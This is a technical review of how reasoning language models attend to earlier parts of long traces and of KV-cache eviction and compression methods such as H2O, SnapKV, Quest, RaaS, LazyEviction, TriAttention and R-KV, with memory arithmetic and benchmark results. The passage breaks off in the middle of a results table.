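# Attention Analysis of Long Reasoning Traces and Key-Value Cache Compression

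## Why long reasoning fills a model's memory

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. On a hard mathematics problem, this reasoning trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). While the model writes, the chip that runs it holds a record of every earlier token, called the key-value cache, or KV cache. The cache grows with each new token, and on a busy server it can take up more memory than the model itself. Two related lines of research examine which earlier parts of a trace a model uses as it continues, and how to shrink the cache, often by deleting the entries of tokens that later steps seem unlikely to use.

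### Attention and what the cache stores

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. For every token, each head multiplies the token's internal vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what kind the token can provide, and the value is the information itself.

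To process a new token, the head compares that token's query q with the key k of every token so far, itself included. The results become attention weights:

weight on token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₜ exp(q · kₜ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the vectors, and the sum runs over all tokens up to the current one. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors.

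Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so later tokens don't change its key or value. Without a cache, the model would recompute the same keys and values at every step. To write token 10,000, it would have to reprocess the previous 9,999 tokens. The cache avoids this work by storing the keys and values, which takes memory. Queries aren't stored because each is used for only one step.

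Above the first layer, a token's cached key and value depend on both the token itself and whatever it attended to in the layers below. The same word at two places in a text therefore has different cache entries, as Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the paper that introduced the widely used serving program vLLM.

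### Reading the prompt, writing the trace

A model handles a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the prompt. Because the whole prompt is already available, the chip can work on all its tokens in parallel, using the large matrix multiplications that graphics processors do well. In the second phase, decoding, the model writes its output one token at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's weights and the request's entire cache from memory, but it performs only a few multiplications with each number it fetches. The arithmetic units are therefore mostly idle, and memory access limits the speed of decoding.

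Operators get some of this capacity back by batching, which means processing many requests together so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. Each request has its own cache, however, which must be fetched separately. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Gossamer*, measured both parts of the computation at growing batch sizes. The layers whose weights are shared across requests came close to the chip's arithmetic limit, while attention levelled off at a low rate however many requests they added.

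Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Long-Decoding Inference with Reasoning-Aware Attention Sparsity* that decoding, the slow phase in which a model generates its output, takes up 99 percent of completion time in reasoning tasks. They also ran one model on 32,000 tokens, split in different proportions between prompt and output. The runs took between about 20 and 1,000 seconds, and they took longer when the model had to generate a larger share of the tokens.

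### The arithmetic for one model

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a small open reasoning model that often serves as a test case in this research. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the output of its own much larger model R1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions: 32 layers, and 32 query heads of 128 dimensions each. There are only 8 key-value heads, because four query heads share each set of keys and values (grouped-query attention). Each number takes 2 bytes at the usual 16-bit precision, and each token needs both a key and a value:

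2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 dimensions × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

A trace of 32,000 tokens therefore needs about 4.2 GB. In *R-KV*, Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report 4.1 GB for a trace of this length and 15.5 GB for the model's weights.

An 80 GB chip, such as Nvidia's H100, has 64.5 GB left after loading the weights. That is enough for 15 such traces at once if no space is set aside for working memory. By the same calculation, the chip could hold about 30 requests of 16,384 tokens or 60 of 8,192. The largest batches Cai and colleagues could run at those lengths with a full cache were 30 and 62.

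They also recorded throughput, the number of tokens the chip produces per second across all requests. At the largest batch, it was 849 tokens per second for 8K outputs and 347 for 16K outputs. A request running alone slowed only from 75 to 69 tokens per second. Most of the loss therefore comes from fitting fewer requests in memory rather than from reading a longer cache for each one, so a method that frees memory can help an operator far more than one that only speeds up a single answer.

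The figure of 131,072 bytes applies to one design. An older Llama model with 32 key-value heads needs four times as much, about 16 GB at the same length. Newer architectures need less, and the survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) lists several. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed vector in place of full keys and values, and Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces most of its full-attention layers with a kind that uses less memory. Most such changes require training. The methods that follow mostly work on a model that has already been trained, and how much they save depends on how large a cache its design requires.

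### Ways to shrink the cache

Eviction permanently deletes some tokens' entries from the cache. An eviction method has a cache budget, the number of tokens whose entries each head may keep, and a selection signal, the score it uses to choose them. A fixed budget stops the cache from growing. For the 8B model, a budget of 1,024 tokens takes 134 MB whether the trace is 5,000 or 50,000 tokens long. If the method deletes an entry that is needed later, new tokens can no longer attend to it, although the information that later tokens had already drawn from it remains in their own entries.

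Sparse selection keeps the whole cache but reads only part of it at each step, so a token skipped at one step is still available at the next. This saves reading time but not memory, so the limit of 15 requests stays the same.

Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the 4.2 GB cache to a little over 1 GB and keeps every token, but makes the stored numbers less precise. The cache still grows in proportion to the length of the trace, but more slowly. Merging replaces the entries of several tokens with a single combined entry, which may lose details specific to each token. These methods can be combined, and Cheng and colleagues argue that a good system should choose among eviction, quantization and merging for each token.

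### Four earlier rules

Most selection signals for reasoning traces descend from a few methods of 2023 and 2024.

The simplest rule, keeping the most recent tokens and dropping the rest, fails badly. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, using the text of a book, Llama-2-13B and a budget of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly matters. The opening tokens have this effect because the attention weights in the formula above must add up to one. A head must therefore put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and models learn to put it on the opening tokens, which every later token can see. Xiao and colleagues call these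 tokens attention sinks. Their method, StreamingLLM, retains the sinks and a recent window. This keeps the model stable but discards everything in between.

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) found in *H2O* that a small set of tokens, called heavy hitters, receives most of the attention. Their method aims to keep the useful tokens from the middle of the sequence by tracking the total attention each token has received. Once the cache is full, each new token replaces the one with the lowest total, but part of the cache is always reserved for recent tokens. The method assumes that past attention predicts future attention.

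*SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compresses the prompt's cache once, just before the model starts to answer. For each head, the method adds up the attention that the last few tokens of the prompt give to every earlier position. It keeps the highest-scoring positions and their neighbours, and discards the others. Without the neighbours, the model may recall the country code of a phone number but get the rest wrong. The method works because the positions that matter at the end of the prompt stay largely the same during the answer. In one test, SnapKV cut documents of up to 380,000 tokens to 1,024 cache entries, and the model could still retrieve a planted sentence with only a small loss of accuracy.

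Quest is the sparse-selection method of the four. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Quest*, start from the prompt "A is B. C is D. A is". The token "B" gets almost no attention until the final "is" arrives, and then it is the answer. A rule that looks only at the past would have thrown it out. Quest therefore keeps the full cache, divides it into pages of, say, 16 tokens, and stores for each page the smallest and largest value of the keys in every dimension. From these two vectors and the current query it computes an upper bound on the score that any token in the page could reach:

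bound = Σᵢ max(qᵢ · minᵢ, qᵢ · maxᵢ)

Quest then reads only the pages with the highest bounds. With 4,000 tokens selected from a context of 64,000, the chip loads an eighth of the data. In a test where the model must retrieve a number hidden in 10,000 tokens of filler, Quest succeeded every time with 512 tokens per step. The eviction methods did far worse, with H2O succeeding in 3 percent of cases and StreamingLLM in 5 percent. The test is hard for them because the question comes after they have deleted tokens, but a reasoning trace may well create the same problem when the model returns to a result from thousands of tokens back.

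### When the model writes the long text itself

Li and colleagues designed SnapKV on the assumption that prompts are much longer than answers. In reasoning tasks, the answer is much longer than the prompt. On AIME 2024, a set of American math competition problems, the 8B model writes about 15,500 tokens on average in reply to a short question. Compressing the prompt therefore saves very little memory, and an eviction rule has to work on the output while the model is still producing it.

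Compressing the cache is harder for a reasoning trace than for a long document. A long document is complete before compression starts, and the question usually comes at the end, so the method can use the question to choose what to delete. A trace is still being generated, so the method must choose repeatedly without knowing which intermediate results later steps will need. It must also repeat the scoring, and Su, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *LongFlow* that signals that are practical to compute once become impractical when a system has to recompute them throughout a long generation. Traces also repeat themselves, and repeated passages can attract attention to one another, a problem that R-KV addresses.

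If compression discards part of a model's working, the model may redo it, which can take extra time and fill the cache again. *AbridgeKV* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three simple rules for keeping a quarter of a small mathematics model's cache: recent tokens plus sinks, random choice, and accumulated attention. Under these rules, between 38 and 58 percent of attempts ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens. With a full cache, about 3 percent did, although on a larger and easier set of problems.

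### Cheaper models or better ones

Research meant to understand models can also make them cheaper or stronger. Here, "spillover" means such a benefit. It is close to what *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls capabilities externalities in its discussion of safety research. Cost-reducing spillover makes a capability that developers can already reach cheaper, while frontier-advancing spillover raises the best capability that any developer can reach. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) draws a similar line for training, between an access effect (the same performance for less money) and a performance effect (more performance for the same money). In its model, a single efficiency gain produces both effects.

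Experiments are needed to show whether that holds for a reasoning model's memory. They have to show that the compression works because it takes into account which steps the model attends to, since a cruder rule with the same budget might do as well. They also have to show whether the saved memory only lowers the price of answers that existing models can already give, or whether developers can use it to build models that solve problems no earlier model could.

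## Attention patterns in reasoning traces and the eviction rules built on them

The most direct way to learn which earlier steps a model uses is to record its attention weights as it reasons. Researchers usually draw the weights of one head as an attention map, a grid with a row for each new token and a column for each earlier one, where a brighter cell means a larger weight. If many later tokens attend to the same earlier token, its column appears as a bright vertical stripe. Three eviction methods for reasoning models, RaaS, LazyEviction and TriAttention, are each based on a pattern found in such maps or in the queries and keys that produce them.

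### Milestone and phoenix tokens

Hu and colleagues inspected the attention maps of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by eye. The model has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so every problem yields 784 maps. They used 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems. They found what they call milestone tokens in 20 to 25 percent of the maps. Later tokens attend strongly to a milestone for a while, then less and less, and never strongly again. They call this the waterfall pattern because a milestone appears as a stripe that fades as it runs down the map.

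They compare milestones to lemmas, the intermediate results of a mathematical proof. In one example, the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It works out the radius and the angle, then states the pair (3, π/2). While the model is working these out, new tokens attend to the early formulas and values. Once it has written the pair, attention shifts to the pair, and the final answer attends only to that.

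Phoenix tokens, which get little attention for more than 128 steps and then become important again, are much rarer, appearing in 1 to 2 percent of maps. Nearly all of them were in the question, which fits the idea that a model goes back to check the problem's requirements. More than 70 percent of the maps showed only the pattern behind StreamingLLM, with attention concentrated on the first and most recent tokens. Keeping only those tokens would probably do little harm to most heads, so only roughly a quarter of the maps give a reason to use a more elaborate rule.

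RaaS turns these observations into an eviction rule based on timestamps. At every step, each cached token whose attention weight exceeds a threshold, usually 0.0001, gets the current step number as its timestamp. When the cache is full, RaaS evicts the token with the oldest timestamp. Many ordinary computer caches also evict the least recently used item, but RaaS counts a token as used when its attention weight exceeds the threshold.

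Hu and colleagues illustrate the rule with a cache that has room for five tokens and a model that writes eight:

- At step 4, the second token's weight is below the threshold, so it keeps its older timestamp.
- At step 5, its weight rises above the threshold and its timestamp becomes 5. The cache is now full.
- At step 6, the third token has the oldest timestamp. RaaS deletes it, computes attention over the tokens that remain and updates their timestamps.
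- Steps 7 and 8 repeat the procedure.

A milestone gets new timestamps as long as the model uses it and becomes a candidate for deletion soon after the model stops. H2O handles this case badly because a milestone that received a lot of attention early on keeps a high attention total long after the model stops using it, and takes up space needed for newer results.

The threshold has to separate the two groups. If it is too low, almost every token gets the latest timestamp and the rule can't distinguish the groups. If it is too high, milestones look unused. Hu and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.0001 marks about half of the tokens at each step.

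RaaS never deletes any part of the prompt, because timestamps can't protect phoenix tokens, which by definition go unused for a long time. Keeping the whole prompt takes little memory when the question is short. When the prompt is long or the cache budget is small, it leaves too little room for the reasoning, so Hu and colleagues recommend using Quest for the prompt and RaaS only for the output.

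The tested version of RaaS works on pages of 16 tokens, because deleting scattered single tokens leaves small gaps in memory and because fast attention programs such as FlashAttention never write out the individual weights that the rule needs. RaaS scores each page from a summary of its keys, as Quest does, and timestamps or deletes the page as a unit. A single milestone token therefore keeps the other 15 tokens on its page in the cache too.

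Hu and colleagues tested RaaS on 200 questions from each of three mathematics sets, with four models and cache budgets from 64 to 1,024 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, RaaS and Quest generally matched the accuracy of the full cache, while H2O and StreamingLLM did much worse. At the smallest budgets RaaS also did badly, because the protected prompt took most of the space. In a separate run of up to 8,000 output tokens, RaaS's memory use levelled off once the cache reached its budget, while Quest's kept growing.

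They also looked at what happens when a model loses its milestones. With H2O and a budget of 128 tokens, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started correctly, lost track, tried the problem again and never finished. Every attempt ran to the limit of 4,000 tokens. But H2O at that budget also deletes much more than milestones, so the experiment doesn't show that losing them caused the failure. The 4,000-token limit also matters for interpreting the main result, because a budget of 1,024 tokens is about a quarter of the longest trace this model could write.

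### Tokens that come back

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly disagree in *LazyEviction*. In their attention maps, many tokens get strong attention, then little, then strong attention again some steps later, a pattern they call token importance recurrence. These tokens include intermediate results from the trace as well as conditions from the question.

Like RaaS, they count a token as active whenever its attention weight passes a threshold. They measure recurrence by the longest gap between two consecutive activations, which they call the maximum recurrence interval (MRI). In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, more than 80 percent of the maps showed recurrence. On MATH-500 and the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, more than 90 percent of tokens had an MRI above 1 across several models.

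That figure doesn't contradict the 1 to 2 percent reported by Hu and colleagues, because the two measure different things. Hu and colleagues counted maps with a gap in attention of more than 128 steps, while an MRI above 1 means only that a token was inactive for at least one step before becoming active again. The threshold for counting a token as active is also low. For the 7B Qwen model it is 0.0001, and the model's prompts and outputs on MATH-500 averaged 2,984 tokens together. By the end of a trace of that length, an even split of attention would give every token about 0.00034, more than three times the threshold.

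For the Qwen model on MATH-500, 80 percent of tokens had an MRI below 175, although outputs could reach 8,000 tokens. Most tokens that regain attention do so after a fairly short gap, so an eviction method that waits briefly before deleting tokens should keep them.

LazyEviction does this by deleting only once every W steps and always keeping the latest W tokens. Zhang and colleagues set W from 50 sample problems, so that it covers the MRI of 80 percent of tokens. The remaining tokens compete for space on a score. With t for the current step and TS for the step at which the token was last active, it is:

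score = exp(−(t − TS) / MRI) + 1 / MRI

A token that has never been active since the model generated it scores zero. For the others, the first term compares the current inactive gap with the longest earlier gap. Suppose two tokens were both last active 50 steps ago. The one whose longest earlier gap was 100 steps scores exp(−0.5) + 0.01, or about 0.62. The one whose longest earlier gap was 10 steps scores exp(−5) + 0.1, or about 0.11, so it is far more likely to be evicted. RaaS would rank the two equally because their timestamps are the same.

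The score reflects only gaps that have already ended, so it gives little protection to a token that the model used in quick succession and needs again after 500 steps. The second term can also keep tokens too long. If a token was active at every step for a while and the model then stopped using it, its MRI is 1 and its score never falls below 1, so it can outrank tokens that are still in use. H2O has a similar problem with stale milestones.

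In the experiments, removing the first term lowered accuracy more than removing the second. With a budget of 192 tokens on GSM8K, the Llama model solved 73.6 percent of problems under the complete rule, 69.7 percent without the first term and 73.2 percent without the second. Delaying deletion also helped other methods. H2O rose from 66.3 to 70.0 percent when it deleted tokens only every 25 steps, and RaaS rose from 54.4 to 58.2. Part of LazyEviction's advantage over them therefore comes from the delay alone, during which the cache holds more tokens.

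With half the cache, LazyEviction scored 72.7 percent on GSM8K, against 74.7 with the full cache, and 60.4 percent on MATH-500, against 62.0. RaaS scored 39.9 percent on GSM8K, almost 35 points below the full cache. Much of that drop comes from RaaS keeping the whole prompt in a small cache, a problem Hu and colleagues had warned about. Prompts averaged 86 tokens and outputs 258, so half the cache was about 172 tokens, and the prompt took up half of it.

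These traces are far shorter than those that cause memory problems in practice. Average output length ranged from 258 tokens for the Llama model on GSM8K to 2,855 for the Qwen model on MATH-500. A gap that fits inside a window of a few dozen tokens on a grade-school problem could be much longer in a 30,000-token trace.

### Predicting attention from distance

RaaS and LazyEviction predict future attention from past attention. *TriAttention* (2026), by researchers at MIT, Nvidia and Zhejiang University, argues that past queries are poor evidence of future attention because of how most current models encode position.

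With rotary position encoding, or RoPE, a head splits each query and key into pairs of numbers. It treats each pair as an arrow in a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed ω. At the usual settings, the fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest needs tens of thousands. Because queries and keys rotate in the same way, the tokens' positions affect the dot product only through the distance between them.

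Old queries are unreliable for scoring keys for eviction. A query at position 5,000 points in a different direction from an otherwise identical query at position 9,000, so the attention it gave to a key doesn't show how much the later query will give. Only the most recent queries point in nearly the same direction as the next ones. But a rule that scores keys with only those queries may delete a key that receives little attention from them, even though the model needs it later.

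*TriAttention* cites LazyEviction, where accuracy peaked at a window of about 25, as evidence that the usable window is small. This is weak support because the experiment used a cache of 192 tokens on GSM8K, and the window also determined how many recent tokens the cache had to keep, so a larger window left less room for other tokens. The geometric argument doesn't depend on this experiment.

The researchers then looked at queries and keys before the rotation and found that, in most heads, they barely vary in direction. Whatever the token, its query lies close to one average vector, and the keys likewise cluster around an average of their own. They measure this concentration by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors:

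R = |E[q]| / E[|q|]

R is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. In Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reasoning model, 84.7 percent of heads had an R above 0.95. The average R was between 0.977 and 0.980 on mathematics, code and chat.

If a head's queries and keys are nearly constant before rotation, the only thing left that changes much is the distance Δ between the two tokens. Replacing each vector with its average, marked with a bar, turns the attention score (the q · k of the attention formula) into a sum of cosines:

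score(Δ) ≈ Σ_f |q̄_f| · |k̄_f| · cos(ω_f Δ + φ_f)

The sum runs over the pairs f, and φ_f is the angle between the average query and the average key in that pair. Each head thus has a fixed curve that shows which distances it attends to most. One head may attend most to nearby tokens and another to distant ones.

To check the curve, the researchers compared it with the actual scores in a sequence of about 10,000 tokens, for all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B. For each query, they computed the correlation between predicted and actual scores at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then averaged over queries. The average correlation was 0.72 for the first head of the first layer. The mean across the heads of three models, based on Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, was above 0.5.

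The correlations were weaker across the full set of heads in Qwen3-8B, where only 53.5 percent of heads had a correlation above 0.5 and 13 percent had one above 0.7. Distance explains much of what many heads attend to, but in nearly half of all heads it explains less than a quarter of the variation. Each correlation is also computed from few points, since a sequence of that length has room for only 14 such distances.

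The eviction rule is more precise than the curve, because it uses each cached token's real key k and replaces only the unknown future query with an average:

S(k, Δ) = Σ_f |E[q_f]| · |k_f| · cos(ω_f Δ + φ_f) + Σ_f (1 − R_f) · E[|q_f|] · |k_f|

In this formula, φ_f is the angle between the average query and the actual key. The second sum favours keys with large magnitudes and has more weight in heads whose queries vary. Future queries may come from any later position, so TriAttention averages the score over positions from 1 to 65,536 tokens ahead, spaced at powers of two. It cuts the cache back to its budget after every 128 new tokens.

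The main comparison is with R-KV, which combines recent attention with a measure of repetition. The figures are the percentage of AIME problems solved, averaged over eight attempts at each of 30 problems:

| Model | Budget | 2024, full cache | 2024, R-KV | 2024, TriAttention | 2025, full cache | 2025, R-KV | 2025, TriAttention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,048 | 57.1 | 25.4 | 42.1 | 40.8 | 17.5 | 32.9 |
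| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 512 | 50.4 | 25.8 | 33.8 | 31.4 | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,048 | 43.8 | 34.6 | 42.5 | 34.2 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2,048 | 69.2 | 49.6 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 49.2 |

TriAttention beat R-KV in all eight cases, by between 7 and 17 points, but scored below the full cache in all eight, by about 1 to almost 17 points. With a larger budget of 3,072 tokens, Qwen3-8B matched its full-cache score of 40.8 percent on AIME 2025. The paper's headline claim of 10.7 times less memory compares this budget with the maximum trace length of 32,768 tokens. With 4,096 tokens, the model reached 43.3 percent, slightly above the full cache, but the difference is six attempts out of 240.

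The TriAttention paper also includes a memory test in which the model simulates a search through a network step by step, then must report the complete path from the start to its current position. Losing a single step makes the answer wrong. With a cache budget of 2,048 tokens, TriAttention performed about as well as the full cache for searches of up to 16 steps and fell behind beyond 18. R-KV's accuracy dropped from about 61 percent at 14 steps to 31 percent at 16.

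Comparisons with the other two rules rest on much less evidence. On AIME 2024 with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 30 percent of the cache, TriAttention scored 46.7 percent, LazyEviction and R-KV 43.3, and RaaS 36.7. The figures for the older methods come from tests in the LazyEviction paper. The benchmark has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so TriAttention solved one more than LazyEviction and three more than RaaS. TriAttention's score for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 is 42.1 percent in the main comparison and 45.8 in some of the tests of its components, a difference slightly larger than its lead over LazyEviction.

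TriAttention computes each head's average query from sample text. Qwen3-8B scored 46.2 percent on AIME 2024 when that text was the HTML source of Google's home page, 46.7 percent with chat transcripts, and 43.3 percent with program code. The averages are evidently a property of the trained model and have little to do with reasoning. Removing the distance term, however, cut accuracy on AIME 2024 to 18.8 percent. The most accurate of the three rules therefore gets its results without identifying milestones, lemmas or self-checks, which counts against the idea that good compression requires an understanding of how reasoning traces work.

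### How answers read the trace

The three rules were designed for the reasoning stage. After finishing their trace, models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a clean solution for the user, and this second stage uses the cache differently. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied it at Microsoft by recording attention in three small models distilled from R1. They used 100 samples per model from MATH-500 and another 100 from WildBench, a collection of real user requests on many subjects.

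Averaged over all heads, the answer's tokens attended mostly to the answer itself, but they also gave a substantial share of their attention to the trace and comparatively little to the question. Zhang and colleagues then picked the ten heads in each model that gave the trace the most weight. Most were in the middle layers (layers 8 to 16 of 32 in the Llama model). A few heads in the earliest layers also scored highly, but only because they spread their attention almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions, which are common in the trace. The researchers call the middle-layer group reasoning-focus heads. These overlap little with induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, or with retrieval heads, which look up facts from it.

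A reasoning-focus head often appears as a diagonal line on an attention map. The head attends to the start of the trace when the model begins its answer, then moves forward through the trace as the answer proceeds. The line tends to stop near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had finished a solution and begun to check it. Sometimes there are several parallel lines, apparently one for each solution or check in the trace.

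This is hard to reconcile with the waterfall pattern, in which attention to early results fades permanently and the final answer attends only to the latest one. The difference may come from the models, since Qwen2.5-Math writes a single solution and puts the answer at the end, while the R1 models go over the solution again after reasoning. For the R1 models, a rule that deletes the early steps before the trace ends also removes what these heads would attend to next. The damage might be small if the conclusion is still in the cache, but the attention maps aren't enough to confirm that.

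The heads can also help trace a mistake. When asked to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r), the smallest model wrote "C is 0" without justification and then dropped the constant −24. Attention averaged over all heads pointed only to nearby words, but one reasoning-focus head gave about five times the average weight to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. The model had apparently applied a correct statement about the cubic term to the constant. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a single case, and nobody tested whether removing the remark would prevent the error.

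### Attention and importance

Kolawole and Smith call attention weight "a noisy importance proxy" in *Epiphany-Aware KV Cache Eviction Without the Attention Matrix* (2026). One reason for the noise is that a token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. Attention sinks are the standard example. A token that receives no direct attention late in the trace can also still matter through the cached entries of later tokens that attended to it.

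Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft accept that strong attention doesn't prove dependence, so they added an experiment. They used pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. When they copied the model's internal state at the deciding word of one trace into the run for the other question, the model's preference between the two answers moved by up to about half of the full distance. The contents of the trace therefore affect the answer, at least for short, artificial questions. But the experiment doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning-focus heads in particular, because the researchers replaced the model's whole internal state at that word rather than switching off those heads. Work on receiver heads, which concentrate on a few earlier sentences, combines attention maps with tests of what happens when a sentence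 changes.

The attention maps come from models with a full cache, but a model that has lost part of its cache writes a different trace, which depends on different tokens. A real attention pattern can therefore be a poor guide to which tokens are safe to delete. Accuracy tests only partly address this problem because they compare complete methods, which also differ in how often they delete tokens, how they treat the prompt and how many recent tokens they keep. Other researchers have since rerun several of these eviction rules under more closely matched conditions.

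The observations are also narrow. The milestone and phoenix percentages come from one 7B model and 100 mathematics problems, and the LazyEviction figures from two sets of mathematics problems. But the Microsoft group saw similar patterns on general user requests, and the concentration of queries and keys also appeared in code and chat. The samples are small partly because of the computing time required. Hu and colleagues estimate that a trace of 16,000 tokens takes about eight minutes on the single A100 chip they had, so testing one model with one method at one budget on 200 problems would take more than a day.

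## Repetition in self-checking and the schemes that remove it

RaaS, LazyEviction and TriAttention score each token on its own, so they can fill a cache with many copies of the same statement. Reasoning models often repeat statements, and many of the repeats occur in reflective segments, the parts of a trace where the model rechecks, expresses doubt about or restates earlier work. R-KV, ReasonCache and Think Clearly try to save memory or improve answers by removing this repetition.

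### How much of a trace repeats itself

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, gives a simple example. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and R1 must find the total. It reaches the answer, 3, then checks several times whether "half that much" could mean something else, and gets 3 each time. The researchers call this rumination. They measured it by the share of five-word sequences that recur within a trace and by the variety of the vocabulary. On harder mathematics problems, R1 repeated more sequences and used less varied words.

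Cai and colleagues compared the output of three models distilled from R1 with the reference solutions to MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The models wrote 8 to 14 times as many tokens, and single words and word pairs occurred 5 to 7 times as often on average. Much of the higher word frequency comes from the length, because a longer text on the same subject reuses words even if it never repeats a step. Reference solutions also omit any dead ends their writers tried.

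In *ReasonCache*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared whole steps within each trace. They counted how often each token appeared in each step, ignoring order, and computed the cosine similarity of the counts, which is 1 when two steps use the same tokens in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Depending on the model and benchmark, 15 to 40 percent of steps had a similarity above 0.8 to some earlier step. Some of these steps may differ in meaning from the earlier ones, since 2x + 5 = 10 and 2x − 5 = 10 use nearly the same tokens.

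A repeated check is still useful if it sometimes catches a mistake. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, using a language model to find every point where a trace stated a candidate final answer. More than 90 percent of the reflections between two such points left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 percent replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

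Kang and colleagues also found more reflection on easier problems, whereas R1's rumination increased with difficulty. The two results are compatible because their count covers reflections between stated answers, while the rumination measure includes phrases that recur before the model has any answer.

Repetition seems more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on traces cut off at either the first or the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Training on the longer traces raised accuracy by about 4 points, almost entirely because the models' first answers were right more often.

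### Why attention keeps the duplicates

In one problem that Cai and colleagues examined, 10 percent of a class of 30 students leave early. The model calculates that 3 students leave, then reflects on this 13 times, in 581 words. SnapKV keeps the tokens that the latest tokens attend to most, and here it filled much of the cache with fragments of those reflections.

The latest tokens were part of another restatement, so they attended strongly to similar earlier restatements. Repeated passages raise each other's attention scores in this way and take up cache space needed for facts the model has stated only once. A single example can't show how often this happens, but SnapKV's low accuracy in the same paper's tests fits the explanation.

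### How R-KV chooses tokens

R-KV gives each token an importance score and subtracts a penalty for resembling other tokens. With the settings that Cai and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. The model writes 128 new tokens into a buffer next to the cache. R-KV always keeps the latest 8. With a budget of 1,024, the other 1,144 tokens compete for 1,016 places.
2. For each of these candidates, R-KV looks up the attention it gets from the latest 8 tokens. Where several query heads share the same keys, it uses the highest of their scores. Each candidate then takes the highest value among its neighbours, and the average over the 8 tokens is its importance, I.
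3. R-KV scales all keys to the same length and computes the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. Among keys that are very similar to one another, it sets the similarities of the most recent ones to zero. The aim is to keep the latest copies, which help the model continue more than older ones do.
5. It averages each token's similarity to all the others and turns the averages into positive numbers that add up to one. This is the redundancy score, R.
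6. It keeps the tokens with the highest combined score:

Z = λI − (1 − λ)R

(As printed, the formulas for step 4 discount the matches of old and new copies equally, which would give the latest copies no advantage. The stated aim is probably the better guide.)

Suppose λ is 0.1. A token with I = 0.004 and R = 0.001 scores 0.0004 − 0.0009 = −0.0005. A duplicate with I = 0.006 and R = 0.003 scores 0.0006 − 0.0027 = −0.0021. R-KV evicts the duplicate first because its score is lower, even though it gets more attention.

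The weight on attention, λ, has to be small because attention varies much more between tokens than R does. An average similarity lies between −1 and 1, so after the conversion in step 5 one token's R can be at most e², or about 7.4, times another's. A few tokens get most of the attention, and above λ = 0.1 attention dominates the choice of which tokens to keep. At λ = 0, R-KV ignores attention and may delete the opening tokens that serve as attention sinks. In a test with the 8B Llama model on MATH-500, accuracy was highest at 0.1 and lowest at 0 and 1. MATH-500 is also one of the two benchmarks in the main results, so choosing λ this way may inflate those scores slightly.

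### Accuracy by budget and by share of the cache

Cai and colleagues generated 64 answers to each question. The table gives the percentage correct, with each budget also shown as a share of the model's average output on that benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Budget | Share | Full cache | R-KV | SnapKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 1,024 | 34% | 82.4 | 81.3 | 74.4 |
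| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 512 | 3% | 49.8 | 29.5 | 4.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 1,536 | 10% | 49.8 | 51.6 | 26.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 2,560 | 16% | 49.8 | 53.9 | 39.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MATH-500 | 1,536 | 54% | 94.6 | 92.7 | 90.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2024 | 1,536 | 12% | 65.7 | 55.0 | 36.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2024 | 3,072 | 25% | 65.7 | 64.3 | 52.9 |
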